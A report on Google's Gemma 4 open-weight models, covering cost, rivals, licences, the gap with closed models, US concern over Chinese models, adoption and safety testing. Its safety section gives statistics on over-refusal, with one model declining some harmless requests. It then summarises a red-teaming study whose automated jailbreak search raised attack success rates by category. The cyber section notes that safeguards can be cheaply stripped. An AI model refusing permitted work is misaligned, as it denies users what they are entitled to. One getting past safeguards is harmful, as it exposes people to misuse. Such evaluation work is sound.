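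The closed models cost far more to run than 26B-A4B. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its index at $0.16 for 26B-A4B and $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives $6.24 for OpenAI's model. 26B-A4B takes 17 minutes per task, compared with 19 for GPT-6 Astra and 44 for Claude Fable 5.2.

One attempt by GPT-6 Astra costs as much as 39 by 26B-A4B. Repeated attempts are worthwhile only if the model sometimes succeeds and the company using it can recognise a correct result. 26B-A4B also scored zero on FrontierCode.

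## How does Gemma 4 compare with models from Meta, Mistral and Chinese labs?

Gemma 4 31B is competitive with open models of similar size, but the largest open models are far better at coding and agent work. Its closest Chinese rival, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, scored slightly higher in independent tests but generated two and a half times as many tokens. Meta kept its first Muse model closed but has since published the weights of two others. One of these is almost the same size as Gemma 4 31B and is also licensed under Apache 2.0.

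The best open models are mostly Chinese, and estimates put them about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and asked for American alternatives. Gemma 4 is a plausible substitute for the Chinese models in small jobs but not in the most demanding ones.

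### One graphics card or many

The models differ widely in how much memory they need. At about five bits per weight, as in Google's compressed versions of Gemma 4, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 22 GB and just fits on a 24 GB consumer card. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would take up a terabyte and need 13 data-centre cards of 80 GB each, not counting memory for the cache.

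The table lists the models from smallest to largest, and the first eight fit on one consumer graphics card when compressed. The sizes of the large Chinese models come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Many of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Licence | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21B, 3.6B active | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 |
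| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 24B | Apache 2.0 | June 2025 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | 25B, 3.8B active | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 27B | Apache 2.0 | February 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 30B, 3.5B active | Nvidia's own | December 2025 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | Apache 2.0 | August 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35B, 3B active | Apache 2.0 | February 2026 |
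| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B, 5.1B active | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284B, 13B active | MIT | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 397B, 17B active | Apache 2.0 | February 2026 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 675B, 41B active | Apache 2.0 | December 2025 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 744B, 40B active | MIT | April 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B, 42B active | Muse Model License | October 2026 |
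| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1T, 32B active | Modified MIT | April 2026 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | 1T, 42B active | MIT | By June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6T, 49B active | MIT | April 2026 |

Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral have since released stronger models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. Amazon also released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

The line between the two classes isn't sharp. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB card. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 GB of memory each. Each desktop's chip reads 1.2 TB per second from memory, and the model uses 42 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, with the two machines working in turn, the model can generate at most about 29 tokens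 per second.

Most of the models have an Apache or MIT licence, so Google's licence change removed a disadvantage but didn't put Gemma ahead. Apache 2.0 has one advantage over MIT, which is its express patent grant. Epoch AI still classes Gemma 4 31B as "restricted use", a label that was correct for Gemma 3 but is now out of date.

### Rivals of similar size

Qwen3.5-27B is the natural comparison for Gemma 4 31B, since both are dense and fit on the same graphics card. In independent evaluations, Qwen scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's April index, but Arena's voters preferred Gemma. Qwen is probably a little better at tasks with a checkable answer, and Gemma at conversation.

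Qwen also takes longer, because it writes about two and a half times as many tokens. It is a smaller model, so the card reads about 12% less data for each token, but without a drafter Qwen would still need roughly 2.2 times as long as Gemma for the same tasks on the same card. The delay may not matter for a job left running overnight, but it is easy to notice in a chat window.

The closest match for 26B-A4B is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also a mixture of experts. It uses fewer parameters per token, 3 billion compared with 3.8 billion, so it should generate each token slightly faster. But it needs about 22 GB when compressed, compared with 16.2 GB for Gemma, so Gemma leaves much more of a 24 GB card free for long texts.

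Alibaba's hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest flagship in August 2025, and 1.2 points behind Qwen's 397-billion-parameter model, a gap well within the margins of error. Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B without a score, so its data don't show whether the Qwen model beats Gemma.

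SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) dates Muse Glimmer's release to 10 August, four months after Gemma 4. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes it as a model for agents that run constantly on a user's own Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics card. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, so it competes with Gemma 4 31B for the same users on nearly the same terms. The choice should therefore depend on how well each model does the user's own tasks.

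The other small rivals, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron 3 Nano, handle only text. But gpt-oss-20b fits on a 16 GB card, which 26B-A4B narrowly doesn't, and Nvidia published much of Nemotron 3 Nano's training data, so it suits researchers who want to know what a model learned from.

### The largest open models

Gemma 4 31B looks much weaker beside the large models of late 2026. Amazon (2026) published a comparison alongside the launch of Ergo. The AutomationBench-AA scores, which measure work in online business software, come from an independent public leaderboard. Amazon ran the other two tests itself, using DeepSWE (a public coding benchmark) and a private set of tasks from its own businesses. The last row of the table adds Gemma's AutomationBench-AA score from Artificial Analysis.

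| Model | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | 70.0 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | 49.7 | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 69.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 68.5 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

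Even Muse Spark Open, the weakest of the large open models here, scored ten times as high as Gemma on AutomationBench-AA. Arena ratings don't show a gap like that. In June, Arena voters rated Gemma's 26B-A4B about level with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model 11 times its size.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call the summer of 2026 a breakout period for large open models. DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but in their view nobody did economically valuable work with it. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

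Chinese developers also seem to need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about seven times as high.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta once led the field in open-weight models, though it never released them under a standard open-source licence. Llama 2, released in July 2023, came with a community licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The licence also included an acceptable use policy, much like the old Gemma terms, and barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve rival language models. Meta later relaxed the rule on outputs.

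The approach worked for about two years. By one measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed models when Meta released it in July 2024. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, but the dispute over the version Meta had entered on Arena hurt its reputation.

On 8 April 2026, six days after Google released Gemma 4's weights under Apache 2.0, Meta introduced Muse Spark only as an online service. Meta later released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and those of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark, on 15 October.

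Two Muse models have public weights. Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, while Muse Spark Open is under Meta's own licence "with limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free. Others presumably need a separate agreement. People can download the Muse Spark Open weights from Hugging Face and from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

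Meta will still keep its more advanced Muse Wonder model proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Google similarly releases Gemma's weights and keeps Gemini closed, but it has no open counterpart to Muse Spark Open. Its largest open model has 31 billion parameters.

Alibaba also withholds the weights of some models. It published the weights of its 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but Epoch AI lists the successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an online service.

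### Mistral's mix of licences

The French company Mistral became known for Mistral 7B, which it released under Apache 2.0 in September 2023. Epoch AI also classifies several of Mistral's 2024 models as unrestricted, including Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Pixtral 12B.

Mistral's stronger models had stricter terms. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, came with a research licence, and businesses had to buy a commercial one. The company released Mistral Medium 3 in 2025 without publishing its weights. But in December 2025 it released its largest model, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0.

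Mistral's licence terms can vary even within one family of models. Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters released the same month, has a modified MIT licence that excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. The 24-billion-parameter model in the family is under Apache 2.0. A company therefore has to check the licence of each Mistral model it plans to use, whereas all five sizes of Gemma 4 have the same licence.

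Mistral Large 4, one of the open-weight models in Amazon's comparison, came behind Kimi, Ergo and GLM on all three tests in the table but ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open, so Europe's main open-weight developer is still competitive with Meta. Among models that fit on one card, Mistral Small 3.2 is close to Gemma 4 in size but ten months older.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures the gap in time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better:

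gap = current date − last date on which the leader was not clearly better than today's best open model

The gap averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI study had found three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these samples, which is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

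Kimi K2.6 shows how the strict and lenient tests can differ. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, came out on 18 November 2025, so by the strict test Kimi was at least five months behind on the day of its release. But the two scores have wide, overlapping margins of error, so they could count as equal under the lenient test, which would give a shorter gap.

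Epoch AI's most recent figure covers only cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, the best open model for cybersecurity, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October and also reports a lag of about seven months in a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

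A newer general estimate of the gap between open and closed models is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and measured each open model's lag from the first public closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

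Both methods probably understate the gap because they rely largely on public benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosts, which may serve a degraded copy of an open model.

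Amazon's results fit this pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both of the leading closed models in the table on DeepSWE, which is public, but fell 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private tasks. It beat GPT-5.5 on those tasks, but OpenAI had released that model more than six months before Kimi's weights came out. Amazon benefits from tests on which its own model leads the open models, but that gives it no reason to exaggerate Anthropic and OpenAI's lead.

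Closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released. These estimates can't capture that part of the gap.

### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese models appeal to companies because they can be customised and offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a lower price, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reports that by July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, and that Silicon Valley was mostly resisting.

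On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives its title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". The committees examined three companies:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
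- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere** makes the Cursor coding tool and has built on Chinese models.

The details on Airbnb and DoorDash are from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common these models are. Bot Mutiny found no accusation that any of the three had broken the law. None of them immediately responded to The Record, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

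### The security case and the replies

The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to trace, since anyone can alter it, rename it and build it into another product. In the accompanying press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

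Dependence is a real drawback, but the comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is inconvenient but hardly comparable to replacing equipment on thousands of towers. China can't take back weights that companies have already downloaded, but it could withhold future models. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, and they note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

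When a company hosts a Chinese model itself, spying is the weakest part of the case against using it. The committees accept that running a model in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Local hosting doesn't protect against flaws or biases in the weights, which the committees say ordinary tests may miss. But outsiders can't fully inspect Gemma 4 for such problems either, since Google hasn't released its training data. The argument for preferring Gemma depends on trusting an American developer that is subject to American courts.

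The cyber threat is more serious. According to the chairmen, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

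They conclude that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag doesn't support that, although a lag of five months instead of six would make little practical difference to a bank. Banning Chinese models at American companies wouldn't stop foreign attackers from using them. American open models could add to the problem, since attackers can download those too.

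In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise with a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October. He also pointed to the effort going into repairs and saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working.

The chairmen also argue that much of China's progress depends on American work. They say federal investigations found that Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models for training. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that American labs regard the resulting models as essentially stolen goods.

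The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that have become industry standards, so distillation of this kind can't explain all of their progress. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also argues that China gains from open models because cheap AI spreads through its factories, which then produce specialised data that American developers can't easily obtain.

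### Does Gemma 4 fill the gap?

Smalley reported that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and that they want a national effort to build American open models. Supporters of open models can agree with the second proposal. In a Hudson Institute commentary, Hsu argues that open models prevent a few closed labs from dictating access and prices. Hsu praises Nvidia for releasing Nemotron and wants more American companies to do the same.

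The committees found that the US lacked a competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands", even though Gemma 4 had been available for over seven months and Muse Spark Open for five weeks when they published their report.

For simple, high-volume work, that judgement seems too harsh. Gemma 4 is free to download, comes from an American company and is roughly as good as Qwen's models of the same size. The 31B model could plausibly take over a task like Airbnb's summaries of support cases, though Airbnb would have to repeat its fine-tuning and check the results. Switching an assistant that acts on customers' accounts would be riskier, because Gemma performs unevenly in customer service tests.

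For coding tools like Cursor, the committees are right about Gemma. It scored zero on the hardest test of changes to real software projects, and fine-tuning is unlikely to bring a model of its size level with Kimi or GLM. Ergo, which appeared 11 days after the report, comes much closer. It trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three points on AutomationBench-AA, but it needs servers that most Gemma users don't have.

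## Who uses Gemma 4, and what does Google gain?

Public figures don't show how many people use Gemma 4. Downloads of all Gemma models together passed one billion in August 2026, but that figure counts file requests, many of them made by automated programs. Alibaba's Qwen is well ahead on most comparable measures, though its lead is smaller among people who run models on their own computers. Documented uses of Gemma 4 include a cancer research model and an Indian health app.

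Google says the free models complement Gemini, and it uses them to promote its cloud services and Android. Analysts say Google also wants to compete with other companies' open models, a motive Google doesn't mention.

### The download record

| Date in 2026 | Downloads | Models counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Over 400 million | Earlier Gemma generations |
| Early June | Over 150 million | Gemma 4 only |
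| 20 August | Over 1 billion | All generations |

The April and August figures are Google's. The June figure comes from TechNews' *Gemma 4 12B 開放模型釋出，16GB VRM 筆電上就能運行* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the 12B model.

Downloads of the Gemma family averaged about 16 million a month in the two years before Gemma 4 and about 130 million a month between its release and 20 August. Gemma 4 accounts for much of the rise, but perhaps not all. It initially had about 75 million downloads a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 350 million by 20 August, while the whole family gained 600 million. Either Gemma 4 downloads increased over the summer, or people and programs downloaded the older models far more often than before.

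### What a download counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts one download for each request for a particular small file, usually config.json, which holds a model's basic settings. A request that only checks the file's details, without fetching its contents, also counts.

If a company's test server checks that file every hour, it adds 720 downloads in a 30-day month, although the company has only one copy of the model. If another company copies the 31B model to its own servers once and uses it to answer a million customers, it adds one download. Phones that receive Gemini Nano 4 through Android presumably add none.

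The rule is different for GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file for use on a personal computer. Every file counts, so someone who downloads all ten compressed versions of a model from one page adds ten downloads. The totals can also fall. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, one participant advised treating such drops as corrections to the counter.

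Publishers can get better data that the public can't see. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a paid service that gives publishers anonymised logs of individual requests, which they can use to estimate the number of separate downloaders.

Much of the download traffic on Hugging Face is routine. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That small model, which turns text into numbers for search, had more downloads in that time than Google has counted for all Gemma models combined since 2024. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, so no version of Gemma 4 was among them.

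### Gemma and Qwen compared

Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google in 2026, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). That is fewer than the 600 million that Google reports for Gemma alone since April, so Google's total must include other downloads, such as those from other sites or of copies that other people uploaded.

| Measure | Gemma or Google | Qwen |
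|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's count of downloads, 2026 to about July | 418 million (Google) | 2.045 billion |
| Maker's own count of downloads | 1 billion in two and a half years | 3 billion in six months |
| Maker's own count of derived models | Over 100,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face's count of derived models | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| GGUF downloads per month | About 20 million | 39.6 million |

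Derived models are better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody has to make and publish each one. But the counts depend on the definition. Alibaba claims twice as many Qwen derivatives as Hugging Face finds, possibly because Alibaba includes other sites. Google gave the same figure of 100,000 Gemma variants in April and August, so it probably hadn't updated the count. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000.

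GGUF downloads are the most useful comparison for Gemma 4, because Google designed the models to run on people's own machines. Qwen leads Gemma by almost two to one on this measure, but by nearly five to one in Hugging Face's overall count. The GGUF figure covers all generations of Gemma and includes versions that volunteers made.

Such copies make it harder to count downloads by maker. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced copies back to the original model and credited Qwen with 51% of the language-model downloads it tracked in September, up from 29% a year earlier. By its count, 38% of Qwen's downloads were of copies on other accounts. An AI system writes The Stochastic Parrot's articles, so these figures need confirmation.

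OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, ranks those models by popularity. In mid-2026 the top six all came from Chinese developers, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The article names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, but neither Google nor Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family, so its absence suggests that downloads are a poor guide to hosted use. The ranking also doesn't count people who run Gemma 4 on a laptop.

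### CellGemma and the search for cancer drugs

The best documented use of Gemma 4 is CellGemma, the specialised version of E4B that predicts how treatments change gene activity. *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) presents the model as a way to help researchers decide which cancer treatments to pursue.

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training and tests. The model learned from 564 million single-cell profiles. The researchers then fine-tuned it on ten datasets with 15,905 treatments, including drugs, genetic changes and immune signalling proteins.

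They compared CellGemma with eight other methods in 32 tests on data held out of training. Repeated laboratory experiments don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal model couldn't match every measurement. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each method by its share of the achievable signal:

| Method | Share of achievable signal |
|---|---|
| CellGemma | 49% |
| Simple baseline (the average effect for every cell) | 33% |
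| Best published model that covers a broad range of treatments | 31% |

Google's claim that CellGemma captures "nearly 50% more" signal than a statistical average comes from the ratio of 49 to 33. CellGemma still misses half of what a model could in principle predict. But it was the only broad method to beat the baseline, which is a real advance in a field where complicated models often do worse than simple averages.

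The researchers, who included a team at the University of Pennsylvania, also tried using the model to find drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells produce more of a surface marker, GPNMB. The aim was to make the cancer cells easier targets for CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cells with a particular marker. CAR T cells work well against some blood cancers but less well against solid tumours, partly because many tumour cells carry too little of the marker.

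*New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that researchers used CellGemma to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds and of suppressing each of nearly 20,000 genes, running over a million simulations in total. They then tested promising treatments that were absent from the model's training and evaluation data on thyroid cancer cells with little or no GPNMB. Some compounds raised GPNMB levels and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells.

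Google's announcement, which Ortiz quotes, made a stronger claim than the technical report: the combination "eliminated the tumor cells, while CAR T cells alone could not". Wang and colleagues wrote that the compounds enhanced the killing of tumor cells, but that the effects varied between cell lines and the findings were a "proof of concept". Success with cell lines doesn't establish that a drug will be safe or effective in patients.

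Building CellGemma required access to the weights, because a customer of an online service can't normally add gene names to a model's vocabulary and retrain it. Google owns Gemini and could have done the same with a private model, so open weights matter more for what other laboratories can do next. CellGemma is under Apache 2.0 and needs about 18 GB of graphics memory at full precision, according to Razzaq. A drug company can therefore run it on one workstation and fine-tune it on unpublished results without sending them to Google.

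### Health records, satellites and coding

India's National Health Authority has built Gemma 4 into Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health app with over 100 million downloads. *谷歌Gemma AI模型下載破10億 開發者社群蓬勃但股價滑落* (何, 2026) reported that the model converts complicated medical reports into a standard digital format, which people can store and share. It works with Google's open-source Medical Data Toolkit.

With its own copy of the weights, the authority can process medical records on machines it controls and keep using the version it has tested. It is unclear whether the authority runs the model on its own servers, on phones or in a commercial cloud. The 100 million downloads are of the app, and many people who downloaded it may never have used the Gemma feature.

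NASA and two companies, Satlyt and Starcloud, are putting Gemma models on satellites to analyse images in orbit. A satellite can send only limited data to the ground, so it helps if software on board can pick out the useful images. A closed model that runs only on Google's servers wouldn't help, because the satellite would have to transmit the images first. The source report doesn't specify which generation of Gemma the satellites use.

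Two smaller projects definitely use Gemma 4. The medical assistant for nurses in Zanzibar runs on E4B, and DeepReinforce built some of its Ornith-1.0 coding models on Gemma 4. Both projects needed the weights, the assistant to work without a connection and DeepReinforce to train and publish new models.

Most of the prominent examples come from Google, which chooses successes. They also lack usage figures like those the House committees obtained about Airbnb's Qwen assistant. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell a trial from a service that many people rely on.

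### Projects built on older Gemma models

Several projects that Google uses to promote Gemma predate Gemma 4:

- **BgGPT** is a language model for Bulgarian from the research institute INSAIT.
- **C2S-Scale**, from Yale and Google, analyses single cells. Google says that it helped to find a new pathway for cancer therapy, which researchers confirmed in living cells. A 27-billion-parameter version was one of the eight methods that Wang and colleagues compared with CellGemma.
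- **DolphinGemma**, from Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project, processes recordings of dolphins and predicts the next sounds in a sequence.

These show what researchers can do with open weights, but they aren't evidence of Gemma 4's quality.

### What Google gains

Since the weights are free and other companies may host Gemma 4 without paying Google, the possible benefits are indirect:

| Possible benefit | What Google says | What others infer |
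|---|---|---|
| Loyal developers | Gemma and Gemini "complement" each other | Wide use attracts more developers and more derived models |
| Cloud sales | Promotes Google Cloud for larger workloads | Makers of open models earn money from hosting and hardware |
| A stronger Android | Invites developers to prepare apps for Nano 4 | Not discussed |
| A defence against rivals' open models | Not mentioned | American companies are responding to Qwen |
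| Outside research | AI needs "a collaborative approach" | Not discussed |

The entries on loyalty and competition in the right-hand column come from Fortune, and the one on cloud sales comes from 华尔街见闻. Both sources discuss open models in general or Alibaba's strategy, so applying their points to Google is an inference.

Gemma 4 could plausibly help Google sell cloud services. A developer can start with the model on a laptop and later need more computing power. In its launch post, Google offered to remove "all compute ceilings" for such users and listed several of its cloud services, including some that run on its own chips. Alibaba similarly sells access to Qwen through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa.

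Apache 2.0 weakens this link, though, because the developer can just as easily rent a server from Amazon. Google also made Gemma 4 work well with Nvidia and AMD chips from the start. That makes the models more popular, but it sends much of the spending on hardware to other companies.

The benefit to Android is easier to see. Google needs small models for its own phones anyway, so publishing E2B and E4B probably adds little to the cost. In return, outside developers report faults, such as the garbled function calls some found on phone graphics processors, and write apps that will work with Nano 4. Google gets similar help with the larger models. For example, Bainsla's modification of vLLM achieved a memory saving that the standard software didn't.

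Competition probably matters too, though Google doesn't mention it. Hugging Face's summer report found that Google and Meta had lost some of their earlier lead in open models. Nvidia and AMD had each published over 200 new model pages in 2026, more than any other company, largely to show what their chips can do. If Google stopped publishing models, developers who wanted open weights would build around Qwen or Nvidia's Nemotron instead, and Google would have less influence over their tools and habits.

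### Why Gemma 4 stops at 31B

Google says it chose the sizes so that people could run and fine-tune the models on hardware from phones to developers' workstations. It also has an obvious commercial reason to limit the sizes, which it doesn't mention, because a much larger free model would compete with Gemini for paying customers.

Google's launch post contains no sign that the company trained a larger Gemma 4 and held it back. Google may still have done so, since companies rarely announce models that they decide not to release.

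Google loses few downloads because of the size limit. Models with over 70 billion parameters made up only 3% of Hugging Face's downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Google had almost no downloads in that range, whereas such models made up 88% of downloads for Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

Downloads understate the importance of large models, because one copy on a company's servers can serve thousands of people. The leading models on OpenRouter came mostly from developers that concentrate on large models. To compete with those developers on open weights, Google would have to publish a model much closer to Gemini.

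## How was Gemma 4 tested for safety, and what can Google control after release?

Google filtered Gemma 4's training data and trained the models to follow its content policies. It found "minimal policy violations" in its own tests but has published no figures. In an independent study, the 31B model resisted harmful requests better than three earlier Gemma models, although about half of the attacks that sought misinformation still succeeded.

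Once people have downloaded the weights, Google can't monitor how they use them, ban anyone or recall the models. Gemma 4 probably adds little risk, because people could already download models of similar ability. Google hasn't published the tests of dangerous capabilities that would help confirm this.

### Google's own tests

Besides filtering the training data for personal information and unsafe material, Google DeepMind checked for child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation. It then trained the instruction-tuned models to follow content policies that cover five areas:

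- sexual abuse and exploitation of children
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or explaining how to cause real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google DeepMind's list for Gemma 3 also included harmful disclosure of personal information and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The Gemma 4 list includes neither. Google may still test for both, but health app developers can't assume that it does.

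Google used automated tests and human evaluators, and it tested the models without safety filters, the separate software that online services often use to block harmful prompts and answers. A downloaded model comes without these filters, so testing the model alone was the right choice for an open release.

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, models of all sizes produced minimal violations in response to text and images, improved on earlier Gemma models in every category and rarely refused harmless requests. Google doesn't mention safety results for speech, which three of the five models accept.

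Neither the technical report nor the model card gives a violation rate, the number of test prompts or the rate of unjustified refusals. Readers can't tell whether "minimal" means one answer in 10,000 or one in 50.

Other developers do publish such numbers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another open-weight model, gives a refusal rate of 94.7% for clearly harmful requests, counting answers that steer the user elsewhere as refusals. Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests, so its caution also blocks some harmless ones. Without both rates for Gemma 4, developers can't compare how the two models handle refusals.

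Google's results are also weak evidence of how safe the pre-trained versions are, which it offers for download too. Google filtered the training data for these versions but did not go on to train them to refuse harmful requests.

### An independent test of four generations

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find prompts that would get harmful answers from four Gemma models. Another language model judged the answers. An attack succeeded only if the Gemma model didn't refuse and the judge considered its answer harmful. The table gives the average success rate over three searches per model, in per cent:

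| Type of request | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Copyright | 20.4 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 25.0 |

These rates apply to prompts that the search had refined against each model, not to ordinary use. When Mitra sent 400 standard harmful requests without refining them, Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to 4.6%, only slightly fewer than the two oldest models (5.2%) but less than half as many as Gemma 3 (11.3%).

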